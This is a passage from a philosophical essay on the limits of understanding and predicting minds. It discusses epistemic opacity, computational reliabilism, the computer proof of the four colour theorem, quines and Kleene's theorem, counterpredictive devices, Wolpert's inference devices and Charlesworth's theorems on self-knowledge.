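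The Ackermann function, which another commenter in the same thread mentions, shows more clearly how understanding can go beyond computation. It takes two numbers, and its values grow so fast that A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits and nobody could write out A(5, 5). But it follows a simple pattern in which each operation repeats the one before. The function amounts to addition when the first number is 1, multiplication when it is 2, and raising 2 to a power when it is 3. Someone who followed the rules mechanically for a billion years might never notice this pattern, but someone who sees it understands why A(5, 5) is so large without computing it.

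A defender of Deutsch can reply that the immortal could study her pages as a scientist would, rather than work through them like a clerk. She could look for patterns, change a number and see what happens, and test her ideas. This is a good reply, but she would then be doing research on the AI, and her success would depend on whether there were patterns she could grasp.

### The need for a compact explanation

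A person can understand a system without holding all of it in mind at once. A participant in the online discussion of the immortal said that he understood *Moby-Dick* although he couldn't recite it. He added that he could understand a program given to him in binary code by translating it back into a readable programming language. This is plausible for most software, because a person originally wrote it in such a language. But brains and the weights of language models didn't start out as readable code, so there may be no readable version to recover.

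In the worst case, another participant said, an idea might take 100,000 pages to write down, with no shorter version, and each page would make sense only to someone who had most of the others in mind. Writing it down would not help much, because the reader would still have to take in the pages together.

Anyone who thinks people can fully understand the brain must therefore add to Deutsch's argument the premise that a compact explanation of the brain exists and that people can find it. This doesn't follow from the brain being finite or computable, because a long string of coin tosses is both and almost certainly has no short description. Even a short program that described the brain would not guarantee understanding. Nobody can explain why repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding 1, always seems to reach 1, though the program for doing so fits in one sentence.

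Researchers can investigate the premise that the mind has a compact explanation by studying nervous systems and trained networks. They could show that such an explanation exists by finding one. Showing that none exists would be much harder, because mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every string. Years of failed searching would make a compact explanation less likely but wouldn't rule one out.

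## The view that reliable results can stand in for understanding

People already depend on many processes that nobody can follow, including some in their own heads. For example, someone can recognise a friend across a street without knowing how. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that we can track the inputs and outputs of many of our brain processes but have no access to what happens in between. On the third view, the useful question is when people have good reason to rely on such a process. They can ask this about a brain or a model of one, whether or not it has a compact explanation.

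### Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (not the neuroscientist Mark Humphries) calls these processes epistemically opaque. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is right. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

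Long division is opaque to a child only until the child learns it. A simulation that performs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations stays opaque however much training a person has, because nobody lives long enough to check them all. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are opaque in this stronger sense, and that no group of people could follow them either.

Deutsch's argument allowed a person unlimited time and paper, but Humphreys is interested in what people can do with their limited lifespans and memories. He accepts that mathematical progress can remove some opacity. If mathematicians found an exact formula for something that computers now calculate in billions of small steps, people could follow the formula instead.

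The computer scientist Julian Newman is more optimistic, and blames opacity on bad programming. He argues that programmers who divide their software into well-designed modules can find and correct its errors. But good programmers also hide details from one another so that someone can use a module without knowing how it works. And tidy code does not reduce the number of steps a large calculation needs.

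### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

Humphreys described the problem but offered no solution. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, propose one that they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup that a bad machine made by luck gives no such assurance. The drinker doesn't need to know how either machine works.

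In the same way, Durán and Formanek hold that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. For Goldman, it is enough that a process is in fact reliable, even if nobody can show it. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to give reasons for calling a simulation reliable, and they list four kinds:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification here means checking that the program correctly solves the equations behind it. Validation means comparing its results with measurements of the real world.
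- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Methods that have worked before earn some trust, and programmers learn from those that failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the assumptions and results are sensible.

Durán and Formanek regard expert opinion alone as weak evidence, although climate scientists have to rely on it because they have too little data to validate their models fully. To illustrate robustness, they describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, while the other represented whole local populations and assumed that people within them mix evenly. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the coarser one predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would be infected, which the researchers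 traced to the assumption about mixing. This agreement is useful evidence, but both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so a mistake there could have made both wrong.

Each of these reasons needs its own support. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers is only as reliable as the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

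### Working through the four colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Countries that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians found about ten years later that the proof was wrong.

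Kempe proposed colouring any map by first colouring a smaller one. Gonthier's *Formal Proof* explains how this works for maps in which exactly three borders meet at every corner. If such a map has F regions, counting the area outside it, the average number of sides per region is 6 − 12/F. (A cube's surface has six regions, and the formula correctly gives four sides each.) The average is always below six, so some region must have five sides or fewer.

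If that region has three sides, we can erase one to merge it with a neighbour, colour the smaller map, and then put the border back. The region's three neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free. Similar arguments work for two sides and for four. For a region with five sides, Kempe tried to free a colour by swapping pairs of colours elsewhere on the map, but one swap can spoil another.

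Later mathematicians replaced the five-sided region with larger groups of regions for which Kempe's method does work. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed such a proof in 1976 with a computer. A revised proof from 1995 uses 633 groups, and 137 of these require about 20 million cases each. Someone checking one case a second without stopping would need about 87 years for those 137 groups alone.

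Running the same program again does very little to verify a result, because the program will repeat any mistake the programmer made. Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, dealt with this in 2005 by using Coq, a program that checks proofs. He wrote a procedure to test the groups and a proof that whenever the procedure returns "true", the group really has the required property. Coq checked that proof and then ran the procedure. Gonthier writes in *The Four Colour Theorem* that people need to review only the statement of the theorem, and that Coq checks the other 99.8 per cent.

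The result cannot be validated in the usual sense, since no set of measurements could confirm a claim about infinitely many maps. It is also less robust than it seems. The proofs of 1976, 1995 and 2005 reach the same conclusion, but they share a strategy, and the 2005 proof, written in Coq, uses the 1995 list of groups.

Kempe's mistake in his proof of the theorem went unnoticed for years, even though people could read the proof from start to finish, which is a reason to distrust human checking. There is more reason to trust Coq, because people have used it on many other proofs and would probably have noticed a serious fault. Anyone can also install the public code library, *The Four Color Theorem*, and repeat the check.

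Judging the theorem's statement still requires expert knowledge. If "neighbours" included countries that touch at a point, a round map cut into five slices like a pie would need five colours, and the theorem would be false. If the formal definition of a map left out most maps, Coq might correctly check a proof that didn't cover the maps people care about. Gonthier ran into this problem in 2000, when he proved that part of the 1995 code met its specification and then had to ask whether the specification was right. He solved it by formalising the whole theorem.

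Together these reasons make the theorem about as certain as mathematics gets, although nobody has followed every case. But they don't explain why it is true. In 1998, three years after he helped to produce the revised proof, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". Making the result reliable did bring some understanding, though. To spell out every step for Coq, Gonthier had to look for simplifications, and he found what he believes is a new way to define which maps are flat.

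### Neuroscientists who would change the goal

Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist who maps the wiring of brains, doubts that people will ever understand the brain in the ordinary sense. In a 2020 interview in Nautilus, he said that the word "understanding" has to "undergo an evolution". He compared the brain to New York City, which nobody claims to understand because so much happens there at once, not because data is lacking. He thinks language is the wrong tool for describing millions of simultaneous events because it presents one idea after another.

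Lichtman would rather ask whether scientists can describe the brain. He compares the problem to the stock market, where he thinks the best way to make money is probably to use data about what to buy and when, without understanding economics. His interviewer, the neuroscientist Grigori Guitchounts, was uneasy about this. The wiring diagram of a mouse brain would fill about two billion gigabytes, so any description people can use must leave most of it out. Guitchounts points out that choosing what to leave out already takes some understanding.

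In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni (2018) argues that scientists may come to know far more about the brain without any of them feeling that they understand it. He supposes for the sake of argument that people now know a thousandth of all there is to know about the brain. To learn the rest in 200 years, their knowledge would have to grow by only 3.5 per cent a year, which he finds quite believable. But no individual could absorb it all. He predicts that a neuroscientist in 2118 will laugh at the question "do you understand the brain?" just as neuroscientists do today.

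Yarkoni's main example is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people are left to think about whatever they like. Researchers know that its activity rises when people remember their own past, imagine their future or think about themselves, but most still say they don't know what the network is for. Yarkoni thinks they are looking for a single core function that probably doesn't exist, because the network is a loose collection of systems that happen to be active together. A correct account would describe much smaller parts and would be too complicated to feel like understanding.

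Yarkoni is right that a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to what science has achieved. His claim that a satisfying account of the network cannot exist is less convincing, because researchers would also expect the correlations he lists if the network had a core function that nobody had yet found. And even if a library held all the facts, that would not settle whether any person or group understood the brain.

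In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan says he thinks the chance of a complete understanding is essentially zero. He would be content with a rough model that made good enough predictions or helped doctors design mostly effective therapies. He expects that much of the progress in psychiatry will not depend on knowing the molecular details of particular synapses.

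### What happens under new conditions?

A rough model may be good enough until conditions change. If a process has worked in all of 1,000 trials, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time on cases from the same source. A process that failed more often would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of such a run. The calculation gives no failure rate for cases from a different source. Durán and Formanek themselves claim only that a reliable process will very likely be reliable again in a similar situation.

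People often want explanations for situations unlike those in which the results were reliable. Arjun Bharioke, another of the twelve researchers, says that anyone can predict that a dropped apple will fall, but that someone who understands general relativity can also work out how a black hole behaves. A model of the brain that predicts healthy volunteers well might fail for a patient taking a new drug. The kind of trading rule Lichtman has in mind can lose money when the market changes. AI developers face the same difficulty when users set tasks unlike those in the tests.

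In *Beyond Transparency*, a more recent defence of computational reliabilism, Durán (2026) replies that reliability is more than a track record. He defines it as a tendency to give correct results across an appropriate range of cases, which can include ones that haven't come up yet. Evidence for this tendency comes from how well programmers built and tested the system, how well it fits established science, and how thoroughly researchers have debated and repeated its results.

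Durán illustrates the point with a neural network from 2016. The computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals, and reported that it was right about 95 per cent of the time. To check that it wasn't just memorising faces, they assigned the labels at random and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, no better than guessing. Durán still calls the network unreliable. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, so he sees no scientific basis for reading criminality from a face.

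His verdict on the network is sound, but it relies on what people already know about crime. People need similar knowledge to decide which range of cases is appropriate. With a simulated brain, they could tell whether a new situation resembled the ones they had tested only if they knew which features of the brain matter to its behaviour, and that knowledge is a large part of the understanding that reliability was supposed to replace.

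Durán concedes that his account gives no absolute assurance, and that the hard part is identifying the right evidence in a specific case. He adds that people should stop calling a system reliable if it keeps failing. That correction may come too late when a single failure does great harm. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, overdosed patients because of software faults that inadequate testing had missed. Humphreys raised a related worry, that serious errors can be too rare to affect a system's success rate.

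Explanations can fail under new conditions too. Newton's theory of gravity gives wrong answers near a black hole. But a good explanation usually applies well beyond the cases that led to it. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model predicted the positions of the planets accurately for centuries, but nobody could have used it to plan a flight to Mars, because it doesn't include the forces that act on a spacecraft. Newton's theory does, and engineers used it to plan spaceflights almost three centuries after he published it.

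## What a system can store and predict about itself

If logic alone ruled out complete self-knowledge, that would settle part of the disagreement between the three views. People have offered two arguments that it does. The first, that a brain has no room for a complete model of itself, fails as a general rule. The second, that no system can always predict what it will do next, is sound but covers fewer cases than people often suppose.

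### The model that would have to contain itself

Hayek's infinite regress is a version of the first argument. A model inside a brain is part of that brain, so a complete model would have to include a model of itself, and so on. A perfectly detailed map lying on the ground in the country it shows has the same problem. If the country is 1,000 kilometres wide and the map is 1 kilometre wide, the map must include a picture of itself 1 metre wide. That picture must include another 1 millimetre wide, and the ink is soon too coarse to draw the next copy.

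*A Class of Deductive Theories that cannot be Deterministic* (2012) applies similar reasoning to time and calls the result the Memory Paradox. A memory that included knowledge of its own future state would have to contain that state. But the future memory will also contain everything in the present one, so each would contain the other.

Both arguments treat a model as a full-size copy of what it describes. A model can also be a recipe for producing a description, and a recipe can be shorter than its result. Here is a recipe in English:

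Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes down the whole instruction again, including the part in quotation marks.

Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, a name Hofstadter coined in honour of the philosopher W. V. Quine. In the language Python, 54 characters are enough:

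```
s = 's = {!r}; print(s.format(s))'; print(s.format(s))
```

The first instruction stores the 28 characters between the quotation marks under the name s. These characters match the whole program, except that they have the marker {!r} where the program has the quoted text. The second instruction replaces the marker with the stored text, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The marker has 4 characters and the quoted text has 30, so the output has 28 − 4 + 30 = 54 characters and is identical to the program.

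The regress never starts because the stored text has a gap where a picture of itself would go. The program fills the gap with the same text it uses as a template, so one copy is enough. Cells also use DNA in two ways, building proteins from it and copying it when they divide.

In 1938 the American mathematician Stephen Kleene proved that for any job a program can do with the text of a program, such as counting its characters, some program does that job on its own text. This result is called the recursion theorem. If f(p, x) is the result of the job for a program text p and any further input x, then there is a program e that outputs f(e, x) for every x. In the Python example, replacing print(s.format(s)) with print(len(s.format(s))) in both places gives a program that prints 64, its own length.

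A complete description of a system can therefore fit inside the system. Kleene's theorem doesn't show that a brain contains such a description, and it covers a program's fixed text rather than everything in memory at a given moment. A snapshot of the whole memory, stored in that same memory, would have to describe itself too, which is possible for some states but not for most. Suppose a memory has 20 bits and uses 10 of them for a model of all 20. The memory has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, but the model has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so at most one memory state in 1,024 can contain an accurate model of itself.

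A brain could therefore keep a full record of its current state only if most of that state could be derived from a much smaller part of it. Scientists can avoid this limit by keeping the record on a disk outside the brain.

Having a complete description is also different from understanding it. The quine prints its own text without working out anything about it. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that there is no general method for working out a program's behaviour from its text. If some programs show a behaviour and others don't, such as eventually printing a 7, no single program can read the text of every program and correctly tell whether it shows that behaviour. Many individual programs, including the quine, are still easy to analyse.

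### A machine that does the opposite

The second argument needs only a very simple machine. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When the box is given a forecast of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one.

Let 0 stand for red and 1 for green. If the forecast is P, the box flashes 1 − P. A correct forecast would need P = 1 − P, so P would have to be ½, which stands for neither light. The box isn't random or chaotic, and an electronics student could build one. Ismael points out that extra data and computing power don't help the forecaster if the box receives the forecast before it flashes.

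The same method works against any program meant to forecast the output of other programs. Suppose a program F reads the text of a program and forecasts whether it will output 0 or 1. By Kleene's theorem, someone can write a program that obtains its own text, runs F on it and outputs the opposite of F's forecast. F will either be wrong about this program or never give an answer. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because the original version changed the entries along the diagonal of a table. Turing's result about the halting problem has a proof of the same kind.

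Ismael also gives a version without any lights. Someone asks an all-knowing computer, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" If it displays "yes", it is wrong because it didn't display "no". If it displays "no", it is wrong because it did. But if the question is whether the answer will be "yes", the computer cannot go wrong, because either reply makes itself true. Likewise, a box that always flashed the forecast light would make every forecast come true. A system's forecast about itself therefore fails only when making the forecast causes a different outcome.

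### Popper and MacKay on forecasts people hear about

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in two 1950 papers that a calculating machine cannot fully predict its own future states. One of his arguments uses Gödel's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a machine whether it would later be able to determine if the information it then had was consistent. A weakness of this argument is that a machine could answer all such questions with an error message, which would make its behaviour easy to predict.

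Popper took his results to show that even classical physics is not deterministic. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) objects that he confused determinism with predictability. The red and green box supports this objection, because the forecast completely determines what the box does.

In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), the British brain researcher Donald MacKay applies the argument to people. He imagines a "super-scientist" who can see everything in a man's brain and calculate what he will do next. A written description of the part of the brain that controls the man's metabolism would stay accurate if he read it. A description of the part that controls his breathing might not, because reading it could excite him, but MacKay thinks the scientist could allow for this in advance. For example, suppose the man takes 12 breaths a minute, plus one extra for every five breaths in the forecast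 he reads. If the forecast were 12, he would take 14.4, but a forecast of 15 would be correct because 12 + 15/5 = 15.

MacKay thought the scientist could not make such an allowance for the part of the brain that takes in the description. To be correct, the description would have to match the state the brain reaches only after the man believes it. MacKay concluded that no such description is valid for the man, and called the man's choice "logically indeterminate" for him.

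MacKay's conclusion does not hold in general. Reading "You are reading a sentence about brains" helps make the sentence true, so the reader can believe it without being wrong. A more detailed description might work the same way, depending on how the brain responds to it. MacKay's conclusion does hold for someone who is determined to do the opposite of whatever he reads. *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012) compares such a person to the contrary program in Turing's proof.

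### Why a hidden forecaster escapes

Suppose a second forecaster watches someone feed the box the forecast "green". She writes "red" on a card. The box flashes red, so she is right. Her forecast doesn't affect the box because the box never receives it. If someone fed the box her card instead, it would flash green, and she would be wrong.

A blind spot of a system is a true statement about it that the system cannot output as its answer, though another system may be able to. If we treat the box and its built-in forecaster as one system, "the red light will flash" is one of its blind spots. MacKay accepted that a hidden forecast would be valid for the scientist who made it. He denied that it was "the truth", arguing that anyone would be right to believe the truth. But "Maria doesn't know about her surprise party" can be true even though it would become false if Maria believed it. Izolda Takács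 argues that an omniscient predictor cannot exist "even in a Platonic sense". The sealed envelope is a problem for this claim, because contrary behaviour can defeat a forecast only if the forecast reaches the person or machine it is about.

A person can sometimes work out a forecast that has been kept from him. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers someone who wants to prove a predictor wrong, knows all the information the predictor has, and has time to calculate what it implies. If the information implied that he would choose porridge, he could work this out and choose prunes instead. Scriven concludes that the information either implies a false forecast or doesn't imply one at all.

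Those conditions are demanding. Scriven's argument does not apply to a scientist with a brain scan that the subject has never seen. Scriven also accepts that a third person could predict the whole contest if the subject neither cared about defying her nor knew what she knew. Even a determined subject can defy only a limited number of predictors at once. If he must choose one of three lights, he can prove two forecasters wrong, but not three who each name a different light.

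Ismael gives another reason why no predictor inside the universe could be perfect. Influences can travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Something that happens now 290,000 kilometres away could affect the box within a second, but the forecaster cannot know about it yet. This limit applies to forecasts about anything, and it rarely matters for a box on a table.

In everyday life, the forecasts that change what they predict are mostly about people. Predicting the tides in New Zealand doesn't change them, as Ismael notes, but an election forecast can change who turns out to vote. Scriven mentions an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver can tell from the refusal what the agent expects, and may drive more carefully and prove him wrong.

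### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007) states results of this kind more precisely in *Physical limits of inference*. He criticises earlier informal arguments and rejects the claim that a forecast can never allow for its effect on the person who learns it, citing adaptive control theory, the mathematics of controllers that adjust to changing conditions.

Wolpert starts from the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y, defined on these histories. For a history u, the setup X(u) specifies how someone prepares the device, including the question it must answer. The conclusion Y(u) is its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history.

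Let Γ (gamma) be any quantity that can take at least two values, such as tomorrow's weather. A device "weakly infers" Γ if it can reliably answer every question of the form "Does Γ have the value γ?" For each possible value γ, there must be a setup x that occurs in at least one history. In every history where X(u) = x, the conclusion Y(u) must be +1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 if not. A weather device that could reliably answer "Will it rain?" but not "Will it stay dry?" would fail this test.

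Wolpert proves that for every device there is some yes-or-no quantity it does not infer. One such quantity is the opposite of the device's own conclusion, Γ = −Y. The question "Is Γ equal to +1?" then means "Will your answer be no?", which is the question Ismael asked the all-knowing computer. The device answers Y when the correct answer is −Y, so it is always wrong.

The question can also be about the universe without mentioning the device. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe displays its answer at noon. Wolpert takes every possible noon state of the universe in which the display shows "yes" and uses the laws of physics to work out what each becomes by one o'clock. The computer must answer whether the universe will be in none of those one o'clock states. This will be true exactly when the display shows "no" at noon, so the computer is always wrong. Giving it more time or power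 doesn't help, and neither does writing the correct answer into its program.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature could calculate the whole future. Wolpert says his result proves Laplace wrong "in a limited sense". The limits apply to an intelligence inside the universe. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) points out that both Popper and Wolpert require the predictor to be part of the world it predicts, and finds their definitions less suited to studying particular physical processes. Wolpert says the limits are often irrelevant because people usually want answers about a specific set of things. A device could fail on his trick question and still be right about the weather, or about nearly everything its owner will do. Wolpert's definition requires guaranteed success,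 while Charlesworth's theorems apply to agents that make mistakes.

Wolpert shows that for any quantity, even one that a given device cannot infer, some other device can infer it. This means only that a suitable pair of functions exists, and it may be impossible to build the device.

His theorem about two devices is that they cannot weakly infer each other if they meet an extra condition, which he calls being distinguishable. Two devices are distinguishable if, for every setup of the first and every setup of the second, some history contains both, so setting up one device never restricts how someone can set up the other.

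To prove this by contradiction, suppose that devices A and B infer each other. Then A has a setup in which it always correctly answers "Will B's answer be no?", and B has one in which it always correctly answers "Will A's answer be yes?" Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history. If A's answer there is yes, B's must be no, which means that A's answer is not yes, a contradiction. If A's answer is no, B's must be yes, which means that A's answer is yes, also a contradiction.

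Without the condition, the two setups might never occur together, and each device could infer the other. Wolpert also defines a stronger relation, in which one device can choose any setup of the other and reproduce the conclusion the other reaches with it. No two devices can do this to each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

One device can still infer another that cannot infer it. Two neuroscientists could also each have a complete and correct theory of how the other's brain works. The theorem shows only that, if each can take up any question regardless of what the other is doing, they cannot both be guaranteed to infer each other's answers correctly.

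### Why a self-simulation falls behind

A system that tries to predict itself by simulation can also produce its predictions too late. Suppose a computer performs a million steps a second and needs ten steps to simulate one step of a computer like itself. Simulating its next second takes ten million steps, or ten seconds, so the prediction arrives nine seconds late. Simulating its next hour takes ten hours, so that prediction arrives nine hours late.

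Suppose again that a computer takes ten steps to simulate one, and that it simulates itself from the moment it starts. After a million steps, it has simulated its own first 100,000. Within that simulation, the simulated computer has simulated its own first 10,000 steps. The next levels have reached 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, so the regress stops after six levels. The computer can simulate itself, but the simulation falls further behind the longer it runs.

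If a system used one step to simulate each step of its own future, the simulation would never get ahead of the system. To predict its future in time, the system needs a shortcut that uses fewer steps than it predicts. Regular systems often have one. A program that moves a calendar forward one day at a time would need 1,000 steps to find the weekday 1,000 days from now. But 1,000 is 142 × 7 + 6, so a single division shows that it will be the same weekday as six days from now.

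Some systems have no such shortcut. According to *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, every universal predictor is "too slow" for certain tasks, including predicting its own actions. For example, suppose the forecaster F has a deadline of 1,000 steps. The contrary program runs F on the program's own text for 1,000 steps, then outputs the opposite of F's forecast, or 0 if there is none, and finishes after perhaps 1,100 steps. F therefore cannot correctly forecast the program's output by the deadline.

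A separate, faster computer can predict the output in time. If it also needs ten steps for each simulated step, it can simulate the whole contrary program in 11,000 steps. If it runs a hundred times faster than the original, it finishes by the time the original has completed 110 steps, well before the output appears. The speed limit therefore constrains a brain that simulates itself in full detail, but allows a fast enough machine to simulate the brain in advance. The limit also allows rough self-prediction. Someone who knows that she always falls asleep on long train journeys can predict that she will fall asleep on tomorrow's without simulating any neurons.

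### Explaining without forecasting

The regress, the quine and Kleene's theorem are about what a system can store, while the contrary box, Popper's and MacKay's arguments, Wolpert's theorems and the speed limit are about what it can predict. None of them shows whether a system can explain how it works, which Hayek claimed the mind cannot do.

The designer of the red and green box could print a rule on its side: "This box flashes whichever light the forecast does not name." The rule correctly describes how the box responds to every possible forecast, and it explains each flash. The box could even store and display the rule, but it could not display a correct forecast of its next flash if it had to read that forecast first. Similarly, a person determined to defy every forecast may know exactly how she would respond to each one, and why, but she cannot correctly announce what she will do.

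## Charlesworth's theorems on what a mind or a group can know of itself

Charlesworth, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond, goes further, arguing that blind spots prevent any mind or group of people from fully comprehending itself. His two theorems avoid the assumption that people never make mistakes in reasoning, which weakened earlier arguments of this kind.

### Gödel's disjunction

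The earlier arguments go back to Kurt Gödel's 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society at Brown University. Barcsák (2025), in *The Ethics of Logic*, quotes its central claim that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about equations in whole numbers. One such equation is x² − 2y² = 1, which has the solution x = 3, y = 2. Gödel called a problem "absolutely unsolvable" if no proof the human mind could conceive would settle it. Logicians call this kind of either-or claim a disjunction, and both halves may be true.

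Gödel relied on his theorem that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a machine could list every statement of arithmetic that people could ever prove. If people never contradict themselves, the statement "this list contains no contradiction" is true. But by Gödel's theorem it is not on the list, so people could never prove it. Gödel had shown how to turn such a statement into a problem about an equation, and that problem would be absolutely unsolvable. The only alternative is that no machine can list everything people could prove.

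Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that this is a claim about an idealised human mind. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, he sets out exact rules for truth and for what such a mind can prove, and shows that Gödel's disjunction follows from them.

The philosopher John Lucas in the 1960s and the physicist Roger Penrose in the 1990s went further than Gödel and argued that his theorems show that the mind is not a machine. Suppose someone proposes a machine as a copy of a mathematician. Lucas thought the mathematician could see that the machine's consistency statement is true, although the machine cannot prove it, so she must differ from the machine. But she can see this only if she knows that the machine is consistent. If it is a copy of her, she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

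Raatikainen lists philosophers and logicians who have judged such arguments flawed, including Hilary Putnam, George Boolos and Solomon Feferman. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* collects many objections along with Lucas's replies. Penrose later offered a more elaborate argument, but *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* concludes that no consistent theory can express it straightforwardly.

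### Why Gödel's theorem does not apply to people who make mistakes

Gödel's own, weaker claim also assumes a reasoner who never makes mistakes. A single contradiction lets a standard formal system prove anything. Suppose a system proves both "7 is prime" and "7 is not prime". The first statement implies that either 7 is prime or 0 = 1. The second rules out that 7 is prime, so 0 = 1. The same steps would prove any other statement, including that the system is consistent, so Gödel's theorem would no longer limit what the system can prove.

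Real people contradict themselves. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system of logic, and Charlesworth counts at least four other leading mathematicians of the early twentieth century who proposed inconsistent systems. He also cites experiments on judging large numbers in which a third of the participants were wrong by roughly 30,000 per cent. Yet someone who makes one mistake does not then believe everything, because people don't reason only by formal rules.

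Much of the literature deals with this by leaving real people out. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), for example, sets aside actual minds "with their limitations and defects". Hofstadter treated the idea that we cannot understand our own minds as a metaphorical analogue of Gödel's theorem and did not claim that it followed. Turing remarked in 1947 that nothing follows from such theorems about how intelligent a machine can be if it makes no claim to be infallible. Charlesworth wanted a theorem that would apply to fallible machines and fallible people.

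### The COAT theorem

Charlesworth published his COAT ("Computationalism-impossible Or 'Absolute' Truth") theorem in 2016. He defines an agent as any function from whole numbers to whole numbers, which may give no output for some inputs. The definition is broad because numbers can encode any written question or answer. To treat a real person as such a function, he uses two rules that also apply to chess players. The person gets no outside help while answering, and only their first answer to a question counts. They can take as long as they need.

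For any agent, at least one of these statements is true:

- No Turing machine reproduces the agent's answers.
- There is a specific halting question that the agent cannot answer correctly.

If a Turing machine reproduces the agent's answers, a mechanical procedure can construct the halting question from a description of that machine.

Charlesworth (2014) points out in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* that halting questions include some famous mathematical problems. One example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A program of fewer than two dozen lines can try one combination after another and stop if it finds a solution. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to show that this program never stops.

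Charlesworth makes the agent choose between two statements, "this program stops" and "this program never stops". If he asked about one statement at a time, an agent that called every statement true would be right about every true one.

### Building a question that an agent gets wrong

Suppose that a program S reproduces an agent's answers, and that each halting question is about what a program does when someone gives it its own text as input. The agent's blind spot comes from a contrary program C, which resembles the program that defeated the forecaster F. It works as follows:

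1. C receives the text of a program and runs S on the question of whether that program stops.
2. If S answers "it stops", C goes into an endless loop.
3. If S answers "it never stops", C stops.
4. If S never answers, C goes on waiting.

When someone gives C its own text, C runs S on the question of whether C stops and then does the opposite of what S answers, so any answer S gives is wrong. If S gives no answer, C runs forever, and S has failed to give the correct answer, "it never stops". The agent gives the same answers as S, so it cannot answer correctly either.

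The table shows what happens with three very simple agents that Charlesworth mentions. Each has its own contrary program.

| Agent | Its answer about C | What C does |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "it stops" | "It stops" | Runs forever |
| Always answers "it never stops" | "It never stops" | Stops |
| Never answers | None | Runs forever |

A more careful agent might run any program for 1,000 steps, answer "it stops" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise answer "it never stops". Suppose simulating one step takes ten steps. This agent's contrary program then needs about 10,000 steps to compute the agent's answer. It is still running after 1,000 steps, so the agent answers "it never stops", and the contrary program then stops. An agent that waited 20,000 steps would be right about this program but wrong about its own contrary program, which stops after a little more than 200,000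 steps.

The theorem does not require the agent to be reliable. The construction works even if fewer than one in a hundred of the agent's answers are right, or if the agent contradicts itself.

Charlesworth leaves open whether a program could reproduce a person's answers, and suggests that it might be impossible if the person's thinking depended on genuine physical randomness. However, a person can answer only finitely many questions in a lifetime, and a program can reproduce any finite set of answers by looking them up in a list. Only someone with unlimited time could give answers that no program reproduces, and Charlesworth had set out to avoid such idealised people. The theorem therefore implies that every real person has a blind spot.

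### Groups of people

Charlesworth applies the theorem to any finite group of people who work together. The group can include specialists in every relevant science and computers that handle the tedious calculations. Nobody outside the group may help, as with a chess team.

Suppose a hundred scientists receive a program that gives exactly the answers they would jointly give. Someone uses it to build a second program that runs forever if the scientists agree that it will stop, and stops if they agree that it will run forever. Charlesworth concludes that no group could fully master an AI system that accurately simulated the group, even if the software came from an infallible intelligence.

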